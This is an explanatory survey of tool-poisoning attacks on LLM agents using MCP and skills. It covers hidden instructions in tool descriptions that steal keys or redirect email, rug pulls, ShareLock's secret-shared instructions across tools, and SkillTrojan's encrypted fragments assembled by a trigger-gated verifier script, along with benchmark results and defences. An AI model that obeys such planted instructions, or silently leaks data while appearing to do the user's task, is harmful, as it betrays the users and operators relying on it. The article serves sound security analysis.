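# Multi-tool poisoning attacks with an activation threshold in LLM agents, and how to detect them

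## How agents come to trust tools, and what a threshold adds

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be almost any software, such as a calculator, a mailbox or a company's customer database. The people who run an agent often wrote none of its tools, and the model learns what each tool does from a short description that the tool's provider supplies. In tool poisoning, an attacker exploits this arrangement by planting malicious instructions or behaviour in a tool's description or code, so that the agent serves the attacker while working on the user's task.

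Some of these attacks spread the malicious part over several tools, or over many uses of one tool, and stay inactive until a count reaches a set value, called the activation threshold. Depending on the attack, the count is the number of poisoned tools present, calls made, or pieces of the payload released so far, where the payload is the harmful instruction or program the attack delivers. All of them depend on the ordinary way an agent learns about its tools.

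### One session, step by step

Much of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to discover and call tools offered by servers. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. The project that maintains MCP released the current version in July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

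The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes host, client and server. The host is the application the user works in, for example a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools and runs either on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates one client for each server, which handles traffic with that server alone. Suppose a user has connected a weather server and an e-mail server, and wants the agent to warn a colleague if rain is forecast for tomorrow.

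Each client first requests a list of tools from its server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the format of the reply, which gives each tool a name, a description in natural language, and an input schema. The schema defines in machine-readable form what arguments the tool accepts (for the weather tool, a place name) and can include a short description of each. The host merges the lists from all servers into one registry and puts it in the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next words. When the model starts on the request about rain, its context already contains everything both servers wrote about their tools.

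The model then picks a tool and writes a call containing the tool's name and arguments. The host intercepts the call and passes it to the right server. The server runs its code and returns a result, usually text, which the host adds to the context. The model reads the forecast and decides on its next step, here probably a call to the e-mail tool. The cycle repeats until the model has something to report to the user. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that the host show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but a host can omit both safeguards and still conform.

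Until July 2026, every connection opened with a handshake, and the protocol defined its own sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the current version drops both, so "session" now has only its everyday sense of one stretch of work between a user and an agent. Under a rule tightened in the same revision, a server's tool list may change over time but must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. This forbids a server from rewriting its tool descriptions when an agent reaches a threshold, such as its fiftieth call. However, a malicious server can ignore the rule, which also doesn't cover the results that the server's code returns. A server can still count calls without protocol-level sessions, because an application can keep its own state, as the July announcement points out.

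### The description and the code behind it

An attacker who runs a server controls the text that describes its tools and the program that runs each time one is called. The agent receives the text with the tool list, before it has done anything. The program receives whatever arguments the model sent, and it can misuse them directly or return a result that contains instructions for the model.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, divide the routes into the model's context more finely. The tool description affects the model while it plans, the argument descriptions in the schema affect it while it fills in a call, and the tool's response affects it while it processes the result. They also read the source code of eleven popular frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. All eleven copy the description word for word from the server's reply into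 the model's context, and none checks it for instructions, embedded web addresses or unusual length. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) had already described how deployments treat tool descriptions as trusted metadata, although the text goes straight into the material the model reasons from.

The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional hints about its behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but it gives no such warning about the tool's description.

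Language models are worse than careful people at rejecting a suspicious instruction, such as a demand for passwords in a calculator's manual, because instructions and information reach them through the same channel, as text. The software developer Simon Willison says that a model will trust anything that can feed it convincing text. Security researchers call the general problem prompt injection, and tool poisoning is the special case in which the injected text comes from a tool's provider.

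### Tool poisoning gets its name

The term dates from 1 April 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs published a warning, *MCP Security Notification* (2025), with two demonstrations. The first used a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions that led the coding agent Cursor to read private files on the user's machine, including a login key, and pass their contents to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version that left out the stolen key.

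In the other demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted e-mail server and to a malicious one, which again offered only a tool for adding numbers. This time the tool's description gave the agent a false rule about the e-mail tool. When the user asked the agent to e-mail a named person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, and it works even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

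A tool's description can influence an agent as soon as it enters the context, even if the agent never calls the tool. The description sits next to those from every other server for as long as the host keeps it there. A log of the agent's calls would show only a normal call to the trusted e-mail tool, with one argument wrong.

Two demonstrations on one product establish that an attack is possible. They give no idea how often it works.

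### The first large measurement

The first systematic answer came from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *MCPTox*, a benchmark published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They used 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools to build 1,348 malicious test cases in 10 categories of risk. They ran these on 20 agent settings, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two settings. The highest attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached, was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

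For the lower end of the range one has to go back to an earlier version, Wang, Gao and colleagues' *MCPTox* (2025), which rests on 1,312 cases. There the lowest average belongs to Qwen3-14b with reasoning off, at 5.1%, and the mean over all settings is 36.5%. (That version also breaks its cases down by type of attack, and the three numbers add up to 1,497, so the exact totals deserve less weight than the percentages.)

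Each test paired a harmless request with one poisoned tool, whose description went into the model's prompt beside those of the server's genuine tools. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the model then used a genuine tool to carry out the planted action. If it called the poisoned tool instead, they counted a failure. In every MCPTox success, therefore, the poisoned tool caused harm without being called. Invariant Labs' second demonstration had shown this in one product, and MCPTox shows it in a wide range of models.

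Attacks that altered one argument of a call the user wanted anyway succeeded most often, at an average rate of 46.7%. Descriptions that posed as a background rule and diverted the agent to an unrelated action succeeded 26.7% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still matches the request, which seems plausible but was not tested separately. Reasoning made agents more vulnerable, with the success rate against Qwen3-8b rising from 14.0% with reasoning off to 41.8% with it on.

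In a side experiment directly relevant to thresholds, Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. The success rate fell to at most 0.1%. They suggest this was because the texts contained an action but no condition, so the model never had an occasion to act on them. If they are right, ordinary tool poisoning is already conditional, triggered when the user sends an e-mail or opens a file, for example.

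These results are for models from 2025, and the field has changed since. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall. Success rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, while the rates for nine of the twelve configurations were between 23.4% and 26.1%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models rather than the frameworks.

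The difference between 72.8 and 49.7 doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different scenarios and measures. MCPTox inspected the calls that a model wrote. Shaikh and Montaruli's test was stricter because they ran the tools and required evidence that the agent had dispatched a harmful call, or that a request had reached a server they had set up to catch it. Their results undermine MCPTox's conclusion that more capable models are often easier to poison. Attack success rates were below 2% for Anthropic's newest models, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, but rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that each provider's investment in safety training explains more than model size or age. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified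 the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

MCPTox acknowledges that its tests cannot capture an instruction that lies dormant until something triggers it later, because each test is a single exchange. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist attacks with a threshold.

### Rug pulls

Users or their employers commonly approve a tool once and then keep using it. In a rug pull, an approved tool changes from harmless to malicious. Invariant Labs introduced the term to MCP along with "tool poisoning", and used it for a server that rewrites a tool's description after the client has accepted it. They compared this to software packages that turn malicious in a later release.

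*MCPThreatHive* (2026), a work on threat intelligence for MCP, uses the term more broadly, to include any change in what the server does once users trust it. This broader sense is more useful because the code behind a tool can change while the description stays exactly the same. Approval offers little protection in either case, because MCP gives clients no way to verify that a tool's listing or implementation is still what they authorised, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. The protocol does define a notification for changes to the tool list, but the server sends it, and a malicious server can omit it.

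A rug pull does not need a threshold, because the attacker can manually make the tool malicious whenever they choose. A threshold is involved only if the tool becomes malicious automatically after a certain amount of use.

### What the threshold counts

An activation threshold adds a minimum count to the condition that a poisoned tool already carries. The attack does nothing harmful while the count is below the threshold. Once the count reaches the threshold, the attack can act, but it may still fail because the model can ignore or refuse the instruction. The attack success rate therefore describes only what happens at or above the threshold.

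A threshold limits what repeated testing can reveal. If an ordinary poisoned tool succeeds in 36.5% of attempts, the MCPTox average, and attempts are independent (in practice they are not quite), the probability that it fails in all ten of ten attempts is 0.635^10, or about 1%. With a threshold of k, even ten thousand attempts will not trigger the attack if each stops at k − 1.

A tool-count threshold is the number of poisoned tools that must be present together for an attack to activate. A club might similarly require any three of its five officers to sign before money can leave its bank account. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold, spreading one hidden instruction across several tool descriptions.

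A fragment threshold is reached when running tools have released enough pieces of a payload to reconstruct it. No single piece gives the payload away. Installing the tools does not count toward the threshold, because they release pieces only when they run. SkillTrojan falls into this category, since its payload is assembled from fragments during execution.

A call-count threshold activates an attack after a certain number of calls or rounds. Drifting servers, for example, behave well for a number of calls before they turn malicious, so anyone who stops testing before that point will see only normal behavior. This kind of attack needs only one tool.

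In ShareLock, the best-known attack of the family, the threshold is a number of poisoned tools, not a number of uses. Liu and colleagues take the term from cryptography, where a threshold scheme splits a secret into shares. Installing another poisoned tool may well bring the attack closer to its threshold, but calling the same one a hundred times does not. A threshold on the number of uses describes drifting servers instead.

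The literature has no single name for the whole family, so a search for any one term will miss part of the research. *MCPXKIT* (2025) has a class of "multi-tool" attacks, but that class also includes an impostor tool that takes the name of a legitimate one, which doesn't depend on a count. The relevant category in *ChainWatch* (2026) is the "multi-step" attack, a malicious sequence in which no individual call looks suspicious. This category overlaps with the fragment and call-count cases, but it also includes attacks with no dormant component. Shaikh and Montaruli list triggered attacks, split payloads and rug pulls as separate classes, and *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes ShareLock simply as an attack distributed across multiple descriptions.

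## Splitting one instruction across several tool descriptions

An ordinary poisoned tool carries its whole instruction in one description, in plain language. This is true even when the agent never calls the poisoned tool, as in the attacks that *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates automatically. A person or scanning program that reads the description therefore has all the evidence of the attack.

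Cutting the instruction into five pieces and putting one in each of five tool descriptions has two weaknesses. Each piece still contains words from the instruction, so a careful reader of a single description may notice something odd. And if the user uninstalls any of the five tools, the instruction is incomplete. ShareLock, the attack that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids both problems with a (t, n) threshold scheme, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979. The scheme splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing. In ShareLock, the secret is the malicious instruction, and the shares are in the descriptions of the poisoned tools.

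### Shamir's scheme

Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, trace threshold schemes to a problem with backups. Copying a secret protects it against loss, but each copy is another place it can leak from. A threshold scheme protects against both, because the secret survives the loss of a few shares and a thief who steals only a few can't recover it. They also give the example of the Soviet Union, where any two of the three top state officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile.

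Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Similarly, it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general, t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1, which is a sum of multiples of powers of x up to x^(t−1).

Yang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection*, use the scheme to compare private data sets and set it out in its standard form. The person who splits the secret S, called the dealer, chooses a prime number p larger than S. The dealer then picks t − 1 random numbers between 0 and p − 1 and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial whose constant term is the secret:

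f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Each participant receives one point (x, f(x)) on this curve. Nobody receives the point at x = 0, since f(0) is the secret.

All arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. In ordinary arithmetic, the shares would leak information about the secret. For example, if the coefficients were positive whole numbers, a share of 25 at x = 1 would reveal that the secret is below 25. Remainders don't reveal the secret's size in this way. The modulus must be prime because recovering the secret requires division, and a prime modulus allows division by any nonzero number.

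Take a (3, 5) scheme with p = 17, the secret 13 and the random coefficients 10 and 2, so that f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². The five shares are:

| x | 13 + 10x + 2x² | Remainder modulo 17 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 | (1, 8) |
| 2 | 41 | 7 | (2, 7) |
| 3 | 61 | 10 | (3, 10) |
| 4 | 85 | 0 | (4, 0) |
| 5 | 113 | 11 | (5, 11) |

Now suppose that only shares 1, 3 and 5 are available. A method called Lagrange interpolation recovers the secret by multiplying each share's second number by a weight and adding up the results. To find a share's weight, take each of the other shares in turn, divide its x by the difference between its x and this share's x, and multiply the fractions together:

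- Share 1: 3/(3 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1) = 15/8
- Share 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 5/(5 − 3) = −5/4
- Share 5: 1/(1 − 5) × 3/(3 − 5) = 3/8

Modulo 17, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 13. The three weights become 4, 3 and 11, so the weighted sum is 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 183. Since 183 = 10 × 17 + 13, the secret is 13.

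Any other three shares give the same answer with different weights. For shares 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 24 − 21 + 10 = 13.

Computers store text as numbers, so the dealer can split an instruction one character at a time, using a new polynomial for each character, or treat the whole instruction as one very large number and choose a larger prime.

### What the secrecy theorem covers

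Someone who holds only shares 1 and 3 can compute 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 = 62, but still needs the value of share 5. If that value is 11, the secret is 13. If it is 12, the secret is 7, and if it is 0, the secret is 11. Each of the 17 possible values of the missing share gives a different one of the 17 possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, the two known shares give their holder no information about which secret is correct.

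Desmedt and Slinko call this property "perfect". Someone with too few shares can do no better than guess, however much computing power they have, whereas most encryption is secure only because breaking it would take too long. Liu and colleagues claim the same strength for ShareLock, which they call information-theoretic secrecy. If they implement the scheme correctly, a reviewer who reads fewer than t of the shares cannot recover any word of the instruction from them, so any check that looks for malicious meaning in the share of one description at a time will fail.

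The guarantee depends on correct implementation. Suppose a dealer reuses the coefficients 10 and 2 to split a second secret, 5. The new share at x = 1 is 5 + 10 + 2 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17. The two shares at x = 1 now differ by 8, as do the two secrets. If the dealer reused the coefficients for every character of a text, anyone with a single share of each character could calculate the differences between the characters, which is usually enough to work out the text.

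Professionals make mistakes of this kind too. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) describes two bugs in a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and in most of the active projects derived from it. By choosing a malicious ID at the start, a participant could steal the other participants' secret keys or crash their machines. In the formulas above, the ID is the participant's x, and the point at x = 0 gives away the secret, so a participant with an ID of 0 would learn it. An ID of 17 would have the same effect modulo 17.

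Even a flawless implementation hides only the content of the instruction. The theorem does not cover whether a reader can notice something odd. A share consists of random numbers, while a tool description is normally readable prose about what the tool does. Liu and colleagues call their shares "benign-looking", but how innocent a disguised share looks has to be tested by experiment.

A share also cannot be shorter than the secret it protects. In the example, the missing share needs 17 possible values because there are 17 possible secrets, and with fewer values some secrets could be ruled out. Each share of a long instruction therefore adds a similarly long stretch of random material to a tool description, which a scanner that looks for unusual content could detect without understanding it.

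### All the shares in one place

Shamir's scheme was designed for uses where different people hold the shares and keep them apart. In MCP, the host automatically puts every server's tool descriptions into the same context, so all the shares can already be together by the time the user types a request.

This is convenient for the attacker, but it gives the host the same view. Whenever the attack can work, a scanner that examines the whole registry at once has at least t shares, so the secrecy theorem no longer applies to it. The instruction is then protected only because the scanner lacks the shares' locations and the method for decoding them. That may be good protection in practice, but it is a much weaker kind than "information-theoretic secrecy" suggests.

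Spare shares would also help a defender who knew the encoding, perhaps from an earlier captured attack. In the example, any three shares determine the parabola, and the other two must lie on it. Five unrelated numbers would pass this check by chance with probability 1/17 × 1/17, or 1 in 289. An instruction with a separate polynomial for each of a hundred characters allows a hundred such checks, so a false alarm would be practically impossible. This result is purely mathematical, and the method would still need testing on real descriptions. It would fail against an encoding that the defender had never seen.

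### The trigger and the server update

A share in a tool description has no effect by itself. The attacker must also tell the agent which pieces of text belong together, how to combine them, and to act on the result. According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker plants a covert "reconstruction trigger" during a server update, and the collected shares produce the hidden instruction only after that.

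ShareLock therefore activates only when at least t of the poisoned tools are present and the trigger has arrived. Between installation and update, an agent can have all five poisoned tools connected and still behave normally, so a tester who loaded them all together during that period would see normal behaviour.

The attacker cannot hide the trigger by splitting it into shares like the instruction, because a second trigger would then have to start its reconstruction, and so on without end. The attack must therefore contain at least one part that can be followed without being reconstructed first.

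This gives reviewers a chance to detect the attack when the tool is updated. The new material arrives at an identifiable moment, it differs from a version that someone has approved, and at least part of it must be intelligible without the shares. Reviewers have none of these advantages at the original installation, because there is no earlier version to compare with and the shares are meaningless on their own.

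The update is a rug pull in the broad sense, since it turns approved tools malicious, but it reveals less of the attack to a reviewer than most rug pulls do. *MCP-38* describes a more typical case, in which a security team audits and approves a server, and weeks later an attacker silently replaces the description of its file-reading tool with one that includes instructions to steal data. Comparing the two versions exposes the whole attack. With ShareLock, the harmful content went through the first review as shares, and the update adds only the means of assembling it. A reviewer who reads just the changed lines may see a strange request to combine things, with no indication of what the result will be.

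A change to one description is therefore a reason to review all of them again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that changed tool definitions should require new approval and that reviewers should see every instruction the model sees. Pinning, which stores a fingerprint of an approved tool definition and refuses or flags any change, would catch a trigger that arrives in a description. It would miss one that arrives through the server's code or in a tool's result, because the definition stays the same.

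The July 2026 version of MCP still allows such an update, and the attacker needs only one ordinary-looking release. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the new version shifts security enforcement from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it. Kale, who builds agent systems that connect to companies' tools through MCP, reports that the four main software kits supported the new version by the end of its first day. Liu and colleagues published a month before the new version came out, so they must have tested clients built for earlier versions. The changes don't obviously stop ShareLock, but nobody seems to have rerun the attack since.

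### Who does the arithmetic

Liu and colleagues do not specify in their abstract whether the language model reconstructs the instruction from the descriptions in its context or a program does it. The answer affects both how surprising the attack is and where to look for it.

If the model reconstructs the instruction itself, it must do a lot of arithmetic correctly. An instruction of 100 characters, split one character at a time with a threshold of three, takes 300 multiplications and 100 remainders. If the host records the model's reasoning, this calculation should stand out, particularly when the user's request needs no arithmetic, such as a question about the weather. The agent might also pass the calculation to another tool, in which case the log would show a tool call.

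*MCPXKIT* already describes a multi-tool cooperation attack, in which the tools are flawed as delivered and the agent repairs them with information it finds elsewhere in the shared context. The attack involves no secret sharing, but it shows that a model may combine material from different tools in a way that serves an attacker.

If a program on the attacker's server reconstructs the instruction, the purpose of the shares is less clear. The server could simply store the complete instruction and return it in a tool's result, which a scanner of descriptions wouldn't check. Secret sharing makes more sense if the instruction has to travel through the descriptions, which suggests that it is reconstructed on the agent's side. This is only an inference from the design, and implementation details could prove it wrong.

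### Surviving an audit

Liu and colleagues claim two advantages for Shamir's scheme, secrecy and fault tolerance. Fault tolerance means that the attack still works after a defender removes some of the poisoned tools. Desmedt and Slinko point out that the scheme is equivalent to a use of the Reed-Solomon code, a method of storing data with enough redundancy to rebuild lost parts.

Suppose that an audit removes each poisoned tool with probability 0.3, independently of the others. (The number is only an illustration.) A (3, 5) attack survives if at least three of its five tools remain:

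- Exactly three remain: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four remain: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five remain: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the attack survives about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single poisoned tool. An attack that splits its instruction into five pieces and needs all of them survives only 17% of the time, so survival depends far more on redundancy than on splitting.

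The advantage depends on how good the audit is, as the same calculation shows for other removal rates:

| Chance that the audit removes each poisoned tool | Survival of a single poisoned tool | Survival of an attack needing any three of five | Survival of an attack needing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |

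At a removal rate of 50%, the (3, 5) attack works no better than a single poisoned tool, and above that rate it works worse. An audit that catches most poisoned tools will usually catch at least three of the five, leaving too few to activate the attack. Liu and colleagues claim robustness only against "moderate auditing", a qualification that is essential for a scheme with these parameters.

The table assumes that a share is as easy to find as a plain instruction. If shares are harder to find, which is ShareLock's main claimed advantage, splitting becomes more favourable to the attacker. With a removal rate of 10% for shares and 30% for plain instructions, the split instruction would survive 99% of the time and the plain one 70%.

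Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If all five tools come from one server, and an auditor who finds one poisoned tool removes the whole server, the attack survives only if the audit misses all five. At a removal rate of 30% per tool, that happens 17% of the time. Each additional share gives the auditor another chance to find the attack, so the attacker would have done better with a single tool. The auditor's response to the first find can therefore matter more than the audit's detection rate.

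Altering a share can disrupt the attack more than removing it. If share 5 in the worked example changes from 11 to 12, shares 1, 3 and 5 produce the wrong answer, 7, with no sign of an error. With all five shares, a more elaborate decoder could detect and correct one altered share. It could not reliably correct two, even though the attack still works with two shares missing. A host that rewrote every tool description in its own words might therefore destroy the hidden instruction without detecting it.

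### The reported results

To test ShareLock, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with four multi-tool scenarios and ran it on mainstream language models in two MCP clients. The average attack success rate exceeded 90%. They also report that ShareLock evaded detection based on tool descriptions significantly better than existing single-tool attacks.

An average above 90% is very high for this field, and exceeds the 72.8% that Wang and colleagues measured for the most vulnerable agent in MCPTox. The comparison is loose, however, because Liu and colleagues designed their scenarios around several tools working together, while MCPTox adds one poisoned tool to genuine servers. It is also unclear whether splitting an instruction should make a model more likely to follow it, since the reconstructed instruction is as harmful as the plain-text version. Models might give more weight to text they have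 assembled themselves, but a difference in scenarios or models could equally explain the gap.

ShareLock's average success rate could depend heavily on which models Liu and colleagues tested. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded a 0.4% success rate against Claude Fable 5. If ShareLock had done equally poorly against one model in Liu and colleagues' set, and each model counted equally, the set would have needed at least ten models for the average to exceed 90%, even if the attack always succeeded against the others. Either the set contained few models that resistant, or ShareLock gets past defences that stop ordinary tool poisoning, which would be much more worrying. The abstract does not name the models, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

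It also does not name the detectors, give detection rates, or state which values of t and n the experiments used, so "significantly outperforms" could describe a modest improvement or nearly complete evasion. The result also depends heavily on which single-tool attacks were chosen for comparison. Li and colleagues remark that earlier work often relied on poisoned tools written by hand, and it is fairly easy to evade a detector better than those do. Stronger attacks for comparison include Li and colleagues' own automated attack and ToolHijacker, which *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes as treating the poisoning of tool documentation as an optimisation problem.

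ShareLock's secret sharing helps an attacker avoid detection when an organisation scans tool descriptions or has people read them, as more careful users do. If a framework passes descriptions on unchecked, as all those in Shaikh and Montaruli's study do, there is no detector to evade, and a plain instruction would be just as stealthy.

No independent replication of ShareLock appears to have been published. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* mentions it in a survey of attacks but does not test it. That paper does examine how a fully reproducible evaluation can still report an outcome that depends partly on the label given to each test case. A replication of ShareLock would therefore need to record separately whether the agent reconstructed the instruction, whether it then made the harmful call, and whether the same agent would have refused the instruction in plain text.

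## Payloads assembled from fragments while tools run

ShareLock's parts sit in text that enters the model's context before the agent acts. An attacker can instead put the parts in the programs that tools run, so they combine only while the agent works. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *SkillTrojan*, which they presented at ICML.

SkillTrojan targets skills, which are folders containing written instructions for the model and scripts the agent can run. A skill for querying a hospital's database, for example, might include separate scripts to read the database's structure, build a query, format the result and check it. The agent treats each script as a tool and uses the instructions to decide when to run it. Developers share skills through public marketplaces, and anyone who installs a skill gets both the instructions and the scripts.

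### From fragments to a running program

The attacker encrypts a payload, here a harmful program, with a secret key and cuts the result into N numbered fragments. The attacker puts each fragment into a different script, which still does its advertised job. The attacker also changes the skill's instructions and turns one more script into a verifier that secretly collects the fragments.

None of this has any effect until a request contains the trigger, a phrase or pattern the attacker chose. The altered instructions then make the agent more likely to run the scripts that hold fragments as steps towards answering the user's question. Each script adds its fragment to its normal output, which goes into the run's log. When the agent reaches the verifier, the verifier searches that log. If it finds all N fragments, it joins them, decrypts the result, runs the payload and deletes the fragments. The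 user sees only an ordinary answer.

Feng and colleagues express the verifier's test as set inclusion:

{c₁, c₂, …, c_N} ⊆ F(q)

The left side is the set of N fragments that the payload needs, and F(q), on the right, is the set of fragments that the scripts have released while the agent worked on request q. The test succeeds when F(q) contains all N fragments. Sets have no order, so it doesn't matter which script ran first or whether other tools ran in between. The verifier sorts the fragments by number before decrypting. The attacker needs the test to ignore order because the model plans each task itself, and it may run the scripts in different orders for two similar requests.

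The verifier counts only the fragments released so far, so the payload won't be assembled unless the agent runs the verifier, or runs it again, after the last fragment appears.

### One missing action stops it

ShareLock uses Shamir's scheme, so it can rebuild its payload from any t of its n shares. SkillTrojan splits its encrypted program into N fragments, and its threshold is all N because no fragment can replace another.

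Suppose N is three and the agent runs each fragment-carrying script with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The payload is then complete with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If the verifier also has a 0.9 chance of running at the right moment, the probability that both happen falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

A defender can stop the payload by blocking any one of the N scripts or the verifier, but would have to remove three tools to stop a (3, 5) version of ShareLock.

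SkillTrojan's secrecy is weaker too. In the published algorithm, the fragments, the verifier and the decryption key all belong to one skill, so a reviewer who examines the whole folder has everything needed to recover the payload. The verifier is also suspicious by itself, because it gathers data from the outputs of other tools, decrypts it and runs it as a program, which a script for checking query results has no reason to do. ShareLock has a similar weak point in its reconstruction trigger, which also assembles the payload.

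### The trigger, and a count that starts again with every request

The scripts release the payload only when all its fragments are present and the request contains the trigger. A tester can therefore send any number of requests without the trigger and see no releases.

The fragment count also resets with each request. Feng and colleagues confine fragments to a single run and explicitly exclude attacks that store anything between runs. If a triggered request releases two of three fragments, the next request starts with none. SkillTrojan must therefore reach its threshold within a single run, which takes minutes, and weeks of use bring the attack no closer to activation.

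SkillTrojan's attack success rate covers only requests that contain the trigger. If one request in a thousand contained it, a success rate of 97% would mean that the payload ran on about one request in 1,030. After installation, the attacker has no access to the machine and can reach the agent only through requests, so someone has to include the trigger in one. If the agent is open to the public, the attacker can type it. On a company's internal agent, an employee would have to include it by chance, and a phrase common enough for that is one a tester might also enter. The experiments insert the trigger directly, so they don't address this problem.

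### Results on nine models

In the main test, the agent received clinical questions about electronic health records in ordinary language. For each question, it wrote and ran a query in the database language SQL, and a language model judged whether the result matched the expected one. The default settings were three fragments and a "poisoning ratio" of 0.2, which appears to mean that a fifth of the requests contained the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of the other requests that the agent answered correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the payload ran and left a trace outside the model's text.

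For comparison, Feng and colleagues adapted several older attacks to the same agent. AgentPoison usually performed best among these. It plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as its stored memory. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without the skills | Clean accuracy with SkillTrojan | Attack success, SkillTrojan | Attack success, AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
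| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 89.3 | 97.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.7 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 57.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 72.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.5 | 76.3 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5 | 90.7 | 64.2 | 56.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | 68.5 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.2 | 48.4 | 26.7 | 37.6 |

The 97.2% in the paper's abstract is an outlier. The next-highest result is more than 20 points lower, and the median is 64.2%. SkillTrojan's lead over AgentPoison is under five points on four of the nine models, and it does worse than AgentPoison on Qwen3-VL. The attacks also weren't tested in quite the same way. For the older attacks, the researchers supplied a separate tool that carried out the harmful action, and the model had to choose to call it. SkillTrojan is designed not to depend on that choice,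 so the table doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the payload.

Feng and colleagues argue that a model's ability mostly determines whether it completes the chain of scripts, since it never has to agree to anything harmful. The attack succeeds only if all three scripts run. If they ran independently and the verifier always worked, success rates of 97.2%, 54.3% and 26.7% would require each script to run 99%, 82% and 64% of the time, respectively. Modest differences in how reliably models follow a workflow would then be enough to produce the whole spread.

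Ability can't be the full explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest clean accuracy of the nine models but only a middling attack success rate. In a second experiment, the researchers ran five models on coding tasks in four agent frameworks. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 84% to 100% for the other four models. Sonnet 4.5 may more often take its own route through a task, or it may treat the strange material in the outputs as suspect, but the paper doesn't investigate which. Changing the framework moved any one model's rate by less than six points, which agrees with Shaikh and Montaruli's finding that resistance to ordinary tool poisoning comes mostly from the model.

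The attack also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Attack success rates were 92.8% for GPT-5.2, 66.4% for GLM-4.7 and 63.9% for Qwen3-Coder, all within five percentage points of the rates on health records.

### Why the poisoned agent often did better

Clean accuracy was higher with SkillTrojan installed than without it on seven of the nine models, and it rose by 16 points for GPT-5.2. The gain comes from the useful skills around the backdoor, not from the backdoor itself. The baseline agent in the table doesn't have those skills.

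Feng and colleagues made a fairer comparison for the four open-weight models, testing the poisoned skills against the same skills with the malicious parts removed. The clean skills scored between 1.9 and 6.0 points higher on all four models. In principle, the two versions should behave identically when the trigger is absent, so the gap is either chance or a side effect of the altered instructions.

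A company that replaced a clean skill with a poisoned update might notice a loss of that size, but one that installed the poisoned skill from the start would more likely see an improvement and keep it. GPT-5.2's 89.3% shows that the poisoned skill was useful, but without a comparison with the clean skill, it doesn't show whether the backdoor reduced performance.

### How many fragments

Feng and colleagues varied N, the number of fragments, on GPT-4o mini and found that the attack succeeded most often with three. If each script's chance of running did not depend on N, a single fragment would work best, because each extra fragment is another that can go missing.

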